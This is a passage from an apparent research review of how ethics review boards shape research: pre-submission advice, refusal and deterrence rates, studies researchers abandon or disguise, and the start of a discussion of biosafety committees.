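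### Telling deterrence from rubber-stamping

Strong and weak review are probably easiest to tell apart after a sudden change in the rules. Suppose the lax board adopts the strict board's standard. In the first year researchers, who chose their projects with the old standard in mind, still submit all 1,000 proposals, and the board refuses 100. Once researchers have learned the new standard, submissions settle at 910 and refusals at 10. If a rubber-stamp board announced the same rules, refusals wouldn't rise, and any fall in submissions should fade as researchers found that it still approved everything.

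Something similar happened in thirteenth-century criminal courts, according to a study that Klerman and Lee summarize. At first, private accusers could settle with the people they accused, but judges later began sending settled cases to juries anyway, which probably surprised the parties for a while. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in cases that hadn't settled and 37% in cases that had. Because of the surprise, juries decided cases that normally never reached a verdict, and these were very different from the rest.

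Research boards rarely tighten their rules without warning, and a scandal that prompts new rules may frighten researchers by itself. A change in procedure can also move refusals from one stage to another, as it did for British drug trials. The sudden loosening of a rule offers a useful check, because if the rule was deterring people, proposals of the kind it restricted should start to arrive.

Refusal rates can also be compared between newcomers and researchers who know the board. If refusals come from misjudging a board, newcomers should be refused more often. At the strict board, a group that foresaw only half of the board's objections would have a refusal rate of 5.3%, against 1.1% for researchers who know it well. At a board that approves everything, experience would make no difference. But beginners also write worse proposals, so the better newcomers to study are experienced researchers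 who have just moved from another institution, because they have the skill but don't yet know the board.

Some of Clarke's figures fit this pattern, though he uses them for a different purpose. Connecticut courts granted 90% of one-sided requests for restraining orders over domestic abuse between 2009 and 2013, well below the rate for government wiretaps. People seeking protection from a partner have usually had much less practice in court than government lawyers. They also have far more to gain from a request that is unlikely to succeed, so under the formula for submitting they should apply at lower odds. The comparison is only suggestive, because the courts were also applying different law.

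Taking away a board's power to refuse projects would test whether fear of refusal affects what researchers propose. Bachrach and Baratz describe an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. If the man is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, he would have stopped for an unarmed one, so the gun does not explain why he stopped. Likewise, researchers whose proposals stayed the same after a board lost this power may respect its advice, or may never have taken any notice of it. Telling which is true requires knowing whether they change their plans after hearing the advice.

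Such cases are hard to find for the presidency because, as Cameron points out, every American president has had the veto. He suggests comparing American states instead. Cameron and McCarty suggest looking back to the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when, some historians argue, presidents felt entitled to veto bills only to protect the Constitution. If so, we would expect Congress to have passed more laws that presidents disliked in those years than later. Research boards vary more than presidents do. For example, some institutions follow the NIH's biosafety guidelines voluntarily, though they may be more careful to begin with.

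The length of a board's record without refusals also matters because, as Bachrach and Baratz observe, threats that are never carried out gradually lose their credibility. A board that never refuses should eventually receive a proposal from someone who doubts that it ever will. A single year without refusals is weak evidence. If the American hospital board that disapproved none of its 168 protocols had the strict board's refusal rate of 1.1%, it would still have about a one in six chance of refusing nothing in a year like that. Five such years in a row would be very unlikely. A board that has refused nothing in a decade, despite vague rules and a steady supply of newcomers, is much harder to defend.

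None of these observations distinguishes the strict board from the intimidating one. Refusals would jump at both boards after a sudden tightening, and newcomers would misjudge both. Bachrach and Baratz call what happens at the intimidating board "misanticipated reactions", in which people grudgingly do what they think someone else wants and discover afterwards that they were wrong. Researchers who drop a harmless project may never discover their mistake, since they never ask the board. To tell the boards apart, someone would have to find the 45 abandoned projects and ask the board whether it would have approved them.

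## Advice given before submission to medical ethics committees

A researcher who doesn't know what a board will accept can ask before she submits. The answer may lead her to drop a project that the board would have refused, or to keep a harmless one that she was about to drop because she thought the board was stricter than it is. A few telephone calls could have saved some of the 45 projects that were never submitted to the intimidating board. Advisers seldom write down their advice, so it is hard to find out how often it has either effect.

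### Who gives the advice and what they record

The nearest source of advice is the board's own office, where staff answer questions about forms and rules. Some chairs also take calls about harder problems. Klitzman (2012), in *From anonymity to "open doors"*, interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members of American boards and found that the boards differed greatly in how approachable they were. One board held "clinics" where a researcher could talk through a project with several members. The interviewee from that board said some researchers had been holding protocols back, mostly out of fear that the board wouldn't pass them. On another board, a new member was appalled by a colleague's protocol but refused to suggest changes to him outside the meeting.

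Columbia University's medical centre employs a full-time liaison between researchers and its boards, which handle about 2,200 new studies a year. *A personalized Institutional Review Board Liaison Service* (Abedin, Teller and colleagues, 2020) reports 501 face-to-face consultations in the service's first 30 months. Researchers often asked what criteria the board would use, which ways of recruiting people were acceptable, and where to find recommended wording for consent forms. Many came for help with a protocol that the board had already returned, so only part of this work was advice given before submission.

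Many American institutions also have a research ethics consultation service, usually one to five academics who advise researchers but cannot approve or refuse a study. At Johns Hopkins University, for example, a researcher asked about using "secret shoppers" to find out which shops sold cigarettes to children without checking their age, according to *Complex Research Ethics Question?* (2019). *Current landscape of research ethics consultation services* (Taylor, Porter and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 43 services in the United States and Canada and found that almost two-thirds had completed fewer than ten consultations in the previous year. Their advice often comes late. Most requests to a service in Seattle arise after the researcher has submitted the protocol, according to Relias Media's *Research ethics consultation service is a growing and evolving program*.

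Some institutions have scientific review committees, which usually see a protocol before the ethics board does. They judge whether the study can answer its question and whether the institution can carry it out.

Researchers may bring any of these advisers a rough idea or a finished protocol, and they often receive advice only in conversation. In the survey by Taylor and colleagues, only 40% of services usually or always provided a written report. About two-thirds logged requests, but only two services tracked outcomes, by counting the approvals and grants that followed a consultation. *The Emergence of Clinical Research Ethics Consultation* (Porter, Danis and colleagues, 2018) describes what is probably the fullest collection of cases, a shared repository of more than 350 from several services.

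Early advice is especially easy to lose track of because a project has no reference number until somebody submits it, so Columbia's evaluators couldn't match every consultation to a protocol. To study the liaison's effect, they drew a random sample of 90 protocols, then removed duplicates and any that researchers had never submitted, which left 67. This procedure would have excluded any project that ended before submission because of the liaison's advice.

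A quick approval can also come after a lot of advice. In a group of American projects that returned genetic results to patients and volunteers, boards took between 11 and 90 business days to approve the plans. The fastest approval was at Partners, a hospital group in Boston. According to *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects*, it followed several years of discussions that included the board's leaders.

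### The Israeli military's preparatory process

Unusually, the Israeli military has published figures for both the advisory stage and the board's decisions. Its system grew out of a scandal in 2007, when a television programme revealed that the army had tested an anthrax vaccine on 716 soldiers, several dozen of whom later complained of side effects. Opponents asked the Supreme Court to halt all medical research in the army, and withdrew the petition after the army rewrote its rules in 2008.

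Since then every proposal has had to go through a preparatory process before it reaches the board. The board's secretary, medical specialists, research consultants, technical writers and lawyers help the researcher turn an idea into a full proposal, or adapt a finished one to the army's rules. These rules are stricter than civilian ones because most of the soldiers are young conscripts who may find it hard to say no. For example, commanders are not allowed to attend recruitment meetings. *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military* (Hassidim, Kayouf and colleagues, 2016) reports what happened to all 377 proposals that entered the process between 2013 and 2015.

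| Stage | Proposals received | Exempt from review | Stopped | Passed on or approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparatory process | 377 | 35 | 13 | 329 |
| Board | 329 | 8 | 19 | 302 |

The board refused 19 proposals and the advisers stopped 13, which counts against the strong claim that early influence has a larger effect than formal decisions. Even those 13 stops resemble refusals more than advice, because the advisers judged that the proposals had flaws nobody could fix, and a proposal can't reach the board without the advisers' approval.

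The board refused 19 proposals and the advisers stopped 13, but that gap is too small to support much of a conclusion. Six of the board's refusals were for studies "not in the interest" of the army's medical corps, a ground on which a hospital's ethics committee would probably not refuse a study. Two more were for studies that would have used up a scarce resource. Without those eight, the board's refusals fall to 11, fewer than the advisers' 13. Researchers also discussed with the advisers about 250 other ideas that didn't become formal proposals during the three years. Many of these may have needed more time or lost their funding, but if advice ended only seven of them, early stops would outnumber the board's refusals.

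The order reverses if we count changed proposals instead of stopped ones. The advisers amended about 90% of the initial proposals, or roughly 340, while the board required revisions to 134 of the 302 it approved, or 44%. Hassidim and colleagues also give a figure of 47% without explaining it, perhaps because they added the 19 refusals and divided by all 329 proposals. However, they describe only the board's revisions in any detail. Of the board's 190 requests, 40 were for a simple declaration in the consent form, such as a sentence telling soldiers that refusing to take part wouldn't affect their service. If the advisers' amendments were mostly of this kind, the 340 amended proposals may matter less than the four studies that the board refused because the risk to soldiers was too great.

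The board still had to ask for such sentences 40 times, which is also surprising because lawyers and technical writers had already worked on the proposals. The advisers may not have been very thorough, or the board may have been particular about wording.

The army received an average of 91 proposals a year from 2002 to 2007 and 115 a year after the process began. This suggests that the extra stage didn't deter many researchers, although the army's research may have been growing anyway. Hassidim and colleagues, most of whom belong to the medical corps, believe that the process raised ethical and scientific standards. They don't report what the board refused or changed before 2008, so their figures can't show whether the process raised standards.

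### Checks between submission and the meeting

A British experiment came closer to a fair test of early help, but it tested pre-review. In 2013 the Health Research Authority assigned ethics officers to six English committees. Dixon-Woods and colleagues compared these with 18 similar committees that had none, using the same months of 2012 as a baseline. The officers, who were experienced committee chairs, read each application before the meeting and were supposed to warn the applicant about likely objections. They could then tell the committee which corrections the applicant had agreed to make. The hope was that committees would approve more studies with minor conditions attached, instead of ordering a revision and a second review.

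The six committees with an officer approved 33% of applications at first review both before and during the experiment, while the rate at the 18 without one fell from 29% to 26%. The average time to a decision fell from 33.3 to 32.0 days with an officer and rose from 32.6 to 32.9 days without one. Neither difference in trend was statistically significant. The Health Research Authority had wanted to know whether officers could cut provisional opinions from 70% to 50% of applications. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of that size but could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

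The disappointing result had practical causes. In 31 of the 100 cases with full records, the officer and the applicant never spoke before the meeting. Even when they did, the applicant couldn't correct anything because the computer system locked applications at submission. The committee therefore read the faulty version and had to trust that the promised corrections would be made. An applicant who gets the same advice a month earlier can submit a corrected application, so the experiment provides little evidence about pre-submission consultation. Twelve of the 51 applicants who answered a survey said they would have liked the help before they submitted.

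The officers' advice was mostly sound. Committees agreed with 235 of the 250 points for which the officers recorded a reaction. Yet committees still asked for between six and seven revisions per application, as many as before. Dixon-Woods and colleagues think committees find it hard to resist raising issues, perhaps because a long list shows diligence. If so, this is also a problem for pre-submission consultation, because a committee that receives an application with fewer faults may just look harder for something to correct.

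An American research institute got a better result from a similar idea. From 2010, its staff checked each protocol against a list of likely regulatory and ethical problems before scheduling it for the board. *How Instituting a Formalized Pre-IRB Review Process Improves IRB Review Outcomes*, a summary published by PRIMR, an association for people who work in research ethics, compares 30 protocols from before the change with 30 from after it. The board requested 38% fewer changes in the later group, and the share approved in a single meeting rose from 40% to 60%.

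The rise in quick approvals was from 12 protocols to 18, and with such small groups, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. There was also no comparison board, so anything else that changed after 2010 could have contributed. The fall in requests is more convincing, and it makes sense if researchers could correct their protocols before the meeting, which the British applicants could not do. But the fall may be partly because staff now request corrections that the board used to request. That would make the board look more lenient than it is, as with the Kyrgyz committee.

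### Better studies or better applications?

A drop in requests doesn't show whether advisers have improved studies or only taught applicants what boards like to read. Selker, Welch and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific Review Committees as part of institutional review of human participant research*, studied this question at ten American medical centres, nine of which set up or changed a scientific review committee. Outside experts scored 120 protocols for scientific quality without knowing whether each came from before or after the change.

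The scores did not differ, but this was a weak test because more than 70% of the protocols came from two centres that already had such committees, and researchers there didn't have to respond to the committees' comments. Excluding those centres would have left only 17 protocols from each period, too few to show anything.

The new arrangements slowed some studies down. About 40% of protocols won approval within 22 days in both periods, but the rest took longer after the change, and the median time with the board rose from 24 to 30 days. Boards sent back 93% of protocols, up from 84%. They raised fewer points about whether the institution could carry out the study, presumably because the scientific committee had dealt with that, but no fewer about scientific quality. Selker and colleagues suspect that some boards were enforcing the scientific committee's comments. Early advice can evidently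 add to a board's formal requests as well as replace them.

Interviews at the same centres support the view that researchers take advice because somebody can refuse their project. At five of the centres, the scientific committee could hold up a protocol until the researcher answered its comments, and at two others the board held it up on the committee's behalf. Interviewees said that recommendations from committees without this authority didn't get into the protocols. One centre didn't pass on the statistical reviewers' comments, so researchers there couldn't follow them.

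*Research Ethics Consultation* (Cho, Tobin and colleagues, 2008) offers some contrary evidence. It reports that consultations in a pilot at Stanford University led to modifications, although the consultants had no power over the researchers. The researchers had asked for help, so they were probably more willing to listen than people whose protocols went to a committee automatically. They may also have been thinking about the board's later decision.

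Looking at advice on questions the board doesn't care about is a good way to rule out that last possibility. Ipaktchian (2012) gives an example from Stanford. A scientist studying DNA samples may discover that a participant has an unrelated medical condition, and the board may be neutral about whether or how she tells him. A consultant can recommend which results to return and what the consent form should say about them. If the scientist then changes her plan, she isn't doing it to get past the board, and the participant may learn about a treatable disease. Consultation services could record how often researchers follow this kind of advice.

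Much early advice is only about following rules. A hospital in Tokushima, Japan, logged 125 consultations over five years. *Research ethics consultation* (Yanagawa, Katashima and colleagues, 2018) classifies 84 of them as questions about complying with guidelines and regulations and only six as ethical problems that researchers faced in their work, even though the hospital had left out simple questions about forms and procedure. But at Johns Hopkins, only 18 of 108 questions were about regulations, according to Relias Media's *Ethics consultation services answer faculty questions*. The Tokushima advisers were a doctor and two scientists from the office that supports clinical trials, while the Johns Hopkins service refers regulatory questions to the review board. Researchers probably bring each adviser the questions they think that adviser can answer.

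Boards' comments are also repetitive enough for applicants to learn what to expect. McLinton, Menz and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence-Based Guidelines for Low-Risk Ethics Applicants*, collected all 4,195 comments that reviewers at an Australian university made on 197 low-risk projects in one year, or about 21 per project. Consent, paperwork and methods came up most. McLinton and colleagues want to turn the common comments into guidance that applicants can use before they submit. That would save everyone time, but they warn that a daunting process can lead researchers to focus on getting through it and neglect the integrity of the research.

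Advice doesn't reliably teach researchers even how to satisfy the board. Of the 67 Columbia protocols, the board returned 25 after the consultation, eight of them over the topic the researcher had discussed with the liaison. Some teams hadn't followed the advice, and others had followed it unclearly. Yet none of the 215 responses to the liaison's survey was negative, which suggests that satisfaction surveys, the usual way of evaluating these services, are a poor guide to what advice achieves.

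Two of the services that Taylor and colleagues surveyed proposed a randomized trial comparing approval rates between researchers who had a consultation before submitting and those who did not. This would not show whether the advice improved the projects, because boards eventually approve nearly everything and coaching would help applicants most with getting approved. It would be more useful to have outside experts score the versions of each protocol from before and after the advice, without knowing which was which, and then to check whether the researchers carried out the changes.

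### Where early advice goes wrong

An adviser who also sits on the board may later have to judge a study she helped design, and she may find it hard to criticize. *Points to Consider* (Beskow, Grady and Iltis, 2009) lists conflicts of interest among the problems that can arise between consultation services and boards. Yanagawa and colleagues think advisers should be independent of the committee so that researchers can tell advice from review, but they concede that their own team isn't fully separate, because it also checks documents for the committee.

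Advisers also have a reason to be too cautious. If an adviser calls something acceptable and the board then objects, the researcher will be annoyed with her, but if she talks the researcher out of a design that the board would have approved, probably nobody will know. But an outside consultant can also move a project in a bolder direction. *Who Are You Going to Call?* (Miner, McCormick and Taylor, 2025) reports a consultant's account of a sensitive study that had reached an impasse with the board. The researcher seemed to hope that the consultants could overrule the board. They couldn't, but they brought the two sides together, and the study went ahead in a more careful form.

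The researchers who most need advice may be the least likely to get it. *Optimising research ethics review* (Palmer, 2018) collects evidence that trainees and early-career researchers submit most of the applications that aren't ready for review. They are also the most likely to misjudge a board and drop a harmless project. But the most common way to reach a consultation service is to contact a consultant personally, which is easier for someone who already knows one. Students could see Columbia's liaison only if a supervisor came with them. Many of the consultants Miner and colleagues interviewed thought researchers hadn't heard of their services, but some were reluctant to advertise because they couldn't have handled the demand.

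Board chairs also ration their help. One told Klitzman that his institution paid for 20% of his time but the work took up to 40%. Another normally wrote three pages of detailed corrections for a badly flawed study, but sent only half a page to a researcher who kept submitting sloppy work. This is a reasonable use of limited time, but it means that the quality of a researcher's next proposal depends partly on the chair's opinion of her earlier work.

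The hardest problem to detect is advice that the researcher takes as an order. When a staff member says that the board won't like a placebo, she may be stating a rule, predicting a vote or giving her own opinion, and the researcher often can't tell which. A researcher who follows the advice doesn't get the written reasons, or the decision to contest, that she would get after a refusal. To prevent this misunderstanding, Johns Hopkins tells researchers in a disclaimer that its consultations are only advisory. Some of the boards in Klitzman's study show researchers the regulation behind a demand, which at least helps them tell rules from preferences.

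Even very experienced advisers make wrong predictions. The British ethics officers saw nothing likely to prevent approval in 22 applications, but the committees sent 12 of them back for revision. The officers also found fault with the consent documents in ten applications where the committee found none. An applicant who had asked for advice before submitting would probably have rewritten those documents unnecessarily. That might take her only an afternoon, but the physician with the sleeping-pill trial gave up her placebo group because of one telephone call, and she never found out whether the board would have let her keep it.

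## Studies that researchers drop or never propose because of ethics review

Many researchers who expect trouble from an ethics board never ask it for advice. Some abandon the project, some switch to a method or a group of people that the board is less likely to question, and a few carry on without approval or mislead the board about their plans. These choices affect participants very differently. If a sociologist gives up a survey of teenagers about drugs, the teenagers face no risk from it, but nobody learns what they would have said. If she runs it secretly, they face all the original risk without the board's protection.

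Nearly all the evidence comes from asking researchers what they did. Most of it concerns social scientists, who often feel that boards judge them by rules written for medicine.

### Abandoned projects

Lisa Wynn, an anthropologist who has served on an ethics committee, asked university teachers across Australia how they dealt with ethics review of student research. Her *Ethics review and self-censorship* (2015) quotes the coordinator of an anthropology honours programme, an extra undergraduate year that normally ends in a dissertation. The department had decided that review was "just too hard", so it dropped the research project from the honours year and told students to avoid anything that would need approval, even in their dissertations. The university's ethics committee could have approved every anthropology proposal it received without knowing that these students had stopped submitting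 them.

Wynn interviewed 40 researchers and administrators at 14 universities, according to a summary of her report by the Office for Learning and Teaching (2016). In *What is wrong with ethics review, the impact on teaching anthropology*, Wynn (2017) concludes that many departments were giving up teaching based on students' own research. But her project set out to explore whether ethics clearance was a barrier to such teaching, so teachers with a complaint had more reason than others to talk to her.

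*How ethics committees and requirements are structuring health research in the Philippines* quotes a social scientist who had abandoned experiments "over the mere thought that I wouldn't get approved".

In 2024 a Canadian team tried to find out how often ethics review deters research in the social sciences and humanities. *Beyond protection?*, an opinion piece by the team in University Affairs, reports that 58% of respondents said ethics review had deterred them from doing research at all. The abstract of the journal article by Gallagher-Mackay and colleagues gives that figure as 78%, and says 58% had advised graduate students against collecting their own data. The opinion piece probably used the wrong number. Either figure could include both professors who once dropped a small survey and professors who gave up research on people altogether.

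The bigger problem is that the people who answered may not be typical of faculty. *When Protection Becomes Prevention* (Pulchny, Gallagher-Mackay and Robson, 2026) reports 620 survey respondents, of whom 93 were students. The team had emailed 4,625 faculty members. If all 527 of the other respondents came from that list, about 11% of those emailed replied. If, in addition, nobody who ignored the email had ever been deterred, the share of faculty deterred would be only 7% or 9%, depending on which of the two published figures is right. The true share probably lies between these figures and the published ones, which is a very wide range.

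The Canadian Sociological Association's *Online survey regarding research ethics review experiences and perceptions* concedes that its sample may lean towards negative answers. The invitation may have made this imbalance worse by telling potential respondents about concerns over graduate projects and students' limited opportunities to do research, then asking for help in finding out how common those concerns were. In *Research ethics*, Robson argues that "ethics sprawl" discourages researchers instead of protecting participants.

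### Safer methods and easier participants

Researchers also seem to change projects often, which is less drastic than dropping them. In *Regulating Creativity*, Bledsoe, Sherin and colleagues (2007) describe this happening at Northwestern University. Several of them had sat on the university's review board or worked for it. They emailed three social science departments to ask about colleagues' experiences and received 27 replies. They thought the replies fairly represented the people who dealt with the board most, but those people may not represent their departments.

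One of the 27 had stopped interviewing people on trips abroad and now relied on passive observation and newspaper clippings. Others steered students towards existing data. Studying children was especially unpopular because it required parental consent, an approved script for asking children aged 5 to 9 to take part, and written agreement from those aged 10 to 17. For several years, almost nobody outside education, psychology and linguistics studied children. Some researchers interviewed adults about their childhoods instead, although adults' memories are less accurate.

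In the Canadian survey, 70% of respondents said they had avoided "vulnerable" populations to escape delays, and more than half had left out questions about characteristics such as sex or race. A survey of school discipline that doesn't record race, for example, can't show whether teachers punish black pupils more harshly.

Student theses provide a record that doesn't depend on who answers a survey. Before Canada introduced a national ethics code, an average of 21% of sociology master's theses each year used field work, in which the researcher spends a long time among the people she studies. After universities adopted the code in 2001, the average fell to 5.5%. The share of theses with any human participants fell less steeply, from 57% in 1995 to about 42% in 2004. In anthropology, a discipline built on field work, 48% of master's theses in 2004 relied on interviews alone.

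Interviews suit review boards because researchers can submit their questions in advance, which is hard to do for field work. Wynn (2011), in *Ethnographers' Experiences of Institutional Ethics Oversight*, quotes an ethnographer whose committee wanted the interview questions for a year of field work. The ethnographer expected to ask about a thousand, including "what's for breakfast?"

But interviews also became popular because researchers can code them by computer, hand them to assistants and describe them easily in a grant application. Nobody has compared the Canadian theses with theses from a country that had no ethics review in those years, so we can't tell from the counts how much of the decline the ethics code caused.

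### Going around the board

Few researchers admit to skipping review on principle or for convenience. Wynn's survey had 315 respondents, most of them anthropologists. She recruited them through mailing lists, blogs and letters to 123 universities, and doesn't know how many people saw the invitation. About 40 respondents (13%) never sought approval, but up to 14 of these may have worked at universities that had no ethics review. When she asked for reasons, 12 people said applying was too daunting, tedious, inconvenient or unreasonable, and 11 said formal review wouldn't make their research more ethical.

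Of the respondents, 172 said they applied for ethics review because somebody required it, such as their university or a funder. Another 47 called review useful, standard practice or a moral duty, and only five said specifically that they applied to protect the people they studied. These answers give some support to the view that boards influence researchers mainly through their power to stop studies.

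Other researchers apply for approval but deceive the board. In *The IRB paradox*, Keith-Spiegel and Koocher (2005) argue that researchers who feel unjustly treated may deceive boards, which will rarely detect it. Relias Media's *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* describes their anonymous survey of federally funded researchers and psychologists. They sent out more than 1,000 questionnaires, and Koocher put the number of replies at 400 to 600. Some respondents padded their protocols with boring details and left out the controversial parts. One routinely started collecting data before the board had approved her study. Another lost two appeals, then submitted for publication a paper that used contrived data and stated that the procedures met the board's requirements.

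These stories show that deception happens, but not how often. The project's grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes the collection of incidents as a pilot. It also proposes a more informative test of the theory, in which people read about a researcher's misconduct that followed either a fair or an unfair board decision. Keith-Spiegel and Koocher expected readers to judge the misconduct less harshly if the decision had been unfair. Even if they were right, people may excuse deception they would never attempt.

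Deception also makes a board's early influence hard to measure from its files. Suppose a psychologist removes questions about abuse from a protocol before submitting it. If she asks them anyway in the interviews, the board has changed only her paperwork, but its file will look the same as if she had dropped them from the study.

Some projects can also legally avoid review, because the American rules count a project as research only if its purpose is to contribute to general knowledge. Teachers at Northwestern could therefore let students interview people without approval by declaring that the work was only for a course. This didn't change the risks to the people interviewed, but it meant the students couldn't publish the results, enter them for national prizes or even send them to graduate schools.

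### Which projects disappear

Many of the projects that survey respondents described dropping were small, which suggests that the work of applying deters researchers more than fear of refusal does. A student with one summer for a project can't wait three months for approval, however harmless her questions, while a professor with a long grant usually can. Teachers at Northwestern said they had discouraged students' original research because approval might come too late, or because they had no time to help with the protocol. In the Canadian survey, 71% of faculty respondents avoided assignments that involved collecting data.

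Researchers also overestimate the risk of refusal. A committee wrote to one of Wynn's students that it could not approve her project in its current form. She overlooked the last four words and thought she would have to give up, when she only needed to change a couple of things on the consent form. In more than five years on an ethics committee, Wynn found that projects very rarely remained unapproved after one or two rounds of discussion, even if the researcher rejected all the committee's suggestions.

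Rumours probably add to the fear. In Wynn's survey, 76% of respondents said the committee had recommended no significant changes to the last project they submitted. Only a minority had a horror story of their own, but many who had never had a really bad experience told one about a colleague. A doctoral student who hears such a story can't easily tell how unusual it is.

Committees can also discourage research on powerful people. One respondent had to get written permission from supervisors and chief executives before studying their employees. A company that mistreats its staff is unlikely to agree, so a committee that requires permission may end the study without rejecting it. A 2009 draft of Canada's national policy stated that researchers don't need an organization's permission to study it.

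Some of the missing studies were probably bad. One of Wynn's respondents welcomed ethics review because colleagues had been advising doctoral students to do covert research, in which people don't know they are being studied. Bledsoe and colleagues, severe critics of the system, acknowledge that board members sometimes spot risks that researchers have missed. A researcher who doesn't notice a risk will probably describe her abandoned study as harmless in a survey.

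### The case against the boards

Carl Schneider, a professor of law and internal medicine, doesn't think critics should have to prove how much research the review boards prevent. According to Social Science Space's *Higher Education Reform* (2012), he argues that regulation needs to prevent demonstrable harm and impose a burden in proportion to its benefits, and that the review of social science fails both tests. He also points out that much social science resembles journalism, which the American constitution protects from regulation by Congress. Since a reporter can interview a mayor without a committee's approval, Schneider sees no good reason to require a sociologist to get it.

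Zachary Schrag, a historian who helped design Wynn's survey, argues that officials extended medical rules to the social sciences without evidence that social scientists were harming people. Simon Whitney, a physician, criticizes the review of medical research. If a board delays or discourages a trial of a treatment that works, he counts the deaths of patients in the meantime as a harm of review.

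Critics of ethics review cite many examples. The AAUP, an association of American professors, describes a board that told a linguist to have members of a preliterate tribe read and sign a consent form. Another board told a white doctoral student that he could not interview black doctoral students about their careers, because the interviews might traumatize them. *Procedure versus process* argues that boards can harm vulnerable patients by keeping them out of research that might have improved their care.

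In *How institutional review boards threaten groundbreaking research in higher ed*, Honeycutt and Weiss offer an explanation for this strictness, based on experiments by the psychologist David Levari in which volunteers acted as board members. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, the volunteers began rejecting ambiguous ones they would have approved earlier. If real boards behave like this, deterring researchers from submitting their worst ideas could make a board stricter about the rest, and researchers would then drop some of those too. But Levari's volunteers had no training as reviewers, and a real board has written rules and past decisions to keep its standard steady.

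Defenders of review reply that low-risk research isn't always as harmless as it looks. Bruce Clayman, then chair of Canada's advisory panel on research ethics, made this point in an article posted by SAFS, a Canadian society for academic freedom. He said a survey can't injure anyone physically but can expose private information if the researcher fails to protect the answers. This is a fair reply to the claim that surveys need no safeguards, but it doesn't show that a full application is the best safeguard. A short set of rules on storing data might protect people just as well.

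People who work on dangerous subjects aren't always hostile to review either. In *Dealing with Ethical Concerns in Suicide Research*, a survey of 33 Australian researchers, about half had been asked to make major revisions and almost one in ten had had an application rejected. Most still thought the committees' concerns had had neutral or positive effects. Surveys like this one are biased in the opposite direction from the Canadian survey, because they miss researchers whom committees have driven out of the field.

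The two sides disagree most about who bears the burden of proof. Schneider wants boards to demonstrate the harm they prevent, but a prevented injury is as hard to observe as an abandoned study. Coleman and Bouësseau (2008), in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?*, complain that too few people have tried to find out whether committees improve the protection of participants. Wynn's respondents gave mixed answers. Among those whose committee had asked for major changes, only 8% thought the changes would protect participants, and 32% thought they would harm participants. Yet 56% of all respondents agreed that review in general protects people's rights and welfare.

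Schneider seems right about surveys of adults on ordinary topics, because the possible harm is small and the paperwork stops students from learning how to do research. His argument is weaker for covert studies or research on children, where a single bad project can do lasting damage.

### Separating the board from other pressures

Researchers also avoid topics for reasons unrelated to review boards. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, studied scientists caught up in an American political dispute. In 2003 a congressman tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour, and lost by two votes. A congressional staff member later sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants, most on subjects such as sex and drug use. The NIH defended every grant, and nobody lost funding.

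Kempner surveyed all 162 scientists involved in the dispute and interviewed 30. Of those surveyed, 82 (51%) replied, and half of these had removed "red flag" words from later grant applications. One now described sex workers as "women at risk". Another 7% had reframed their studies to make them less sensitive, for instance by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people from sexual minorities. Some 17% had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them. Four had made career changes, including one who left the country and one who left academic research.

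The scientists in Kempner's survey disguised, altered and abandoned projects much as others do when they expect trouble from a board. They also avoided some of the same subjects, including homosexuality, because politicians might object. A teacher at Northwestern steered students away from studying gay people because the board might object. The two studies came out a year apart, and a researcher who gave up a study of gay teenagers in those years might have blamed the board, Congress or both, depending on which survey she answered.

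Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (2026) measured avoidance of research topics because of government policy rather than ethics review. By late 2025, 21 American states had passed laws restricting how universities teach subjects such as race and gender. In those states, 29% of the researchers surveyed said they had avoided research topics because of state laws or policies. The response rate was only 2.98%, so people angry about the laws may well be overrepresented among the 4,003 respondents.

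Nationally, the figure was 20%. Unless more than two-thirds of the respondents worked in the 21 states, some researchers elsewhere must also have said they avoided topics because of state law. They may have had other state policies or expected laws in mind, but some may have blamed the law for a choice they made for several reasons. Respondents to a survey about ethics boards could blame the boards in the same way.

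Ithaka S+R found that researchers in education and nursing were especially likely to avoid topics, and mathematicians especially unlikely. Education and nursing researchers, unlike mathematicians, study people, so a survey about ethics boards would probably find the same pattern. Comparing disciplines therefore doesn't show whether ethics review caused the avoidance.

In a better survey, researchers would first list the projects they had dropped and then explain why, without being prompted with a cause. The board would then assess those projects to give a rough estimate of over-deterrence, although researchers might make their projects sound safer in hindsight.

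Sudden changes offer stronger evidence because they don't rely on researchers' explanations. *Science under threat* (2026) studies political pressure by examining how economists' choice of topics changed after the American government drew up a list of undesired words. Grayson and Myles (2005), in *How research ethics boards are undermining survey research on Canadian university students*, took a similar approach to boards, comparing four universities with different requirements. They found that legalistic letters and signed consent forms reduced the number of students who answered a survey. But that survey went ahead, so the comparison provides little evidence about studies that never started.

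The American government suspended research at several universities around 2000. *AstralCodexTen IRB history error*, an online post about the period, describes how federal officials stepped up enforcement from late 1998. In 2001 they shut down studies at Johns Hopkins after Ellen Roche, a volunteer in an asthma study, died. Nobody seems to have used these shutdowns to estimate how much research was lost. Someone could do this by comparing the number of new studies on people at the affected universities with the number elsewhere. The comparison would start after the suspensions ended, to avoid counting projects that the government itself had halted.

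The comparison would be imperfect because the suspensions also affected universities that were not suspended. Bledsoe and colleagues report that suspensions elsewhere made Northwestern's administrators anxious and led them to tighten review. If other universities did the same, comparing suspended universities with the rest would understate the loss.

A loosened rule is a cleaner test of whether review deters studies than a shutdown is. In 2005 Northwestern cautiously began to exempt more studies of children from its usual requirements, and Bledsoe and colleagues thought that observational studies of children "may be inching up again". They give no counts, but the board's records should contain them.

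## Biosafety committees and the biosafety officer

A social scientist can drop a study without telling anyone at her university, but a biologist who wants to work with a hazardous organism is less likely to avoid discussing her plans early, because she needs a suitable laboratory and trained staff. At some universities the biosafety officer, who advises researchers and inspects their laboratories, must also review her plans before the committee sees them.

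Biosafety committees mainly decide how securely a laboratory must handle the work, so they tend to influence projects by setting conditions. A condition can be so expensive to meet that the project ends, even though nobody refused it.

### From registration to inspection

The researcher first registers the project, listing the organisms and genetic material, the procedures, the rooms and the staff, and identifying which part of the NIH's guidelines applies. Two categories of experiment need the NIH's approval as well as the committee's, according to George Mason University's guide for its researchers, *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC)*. The guidelines exempt some other work, but George Mason requires researchers to register that too.

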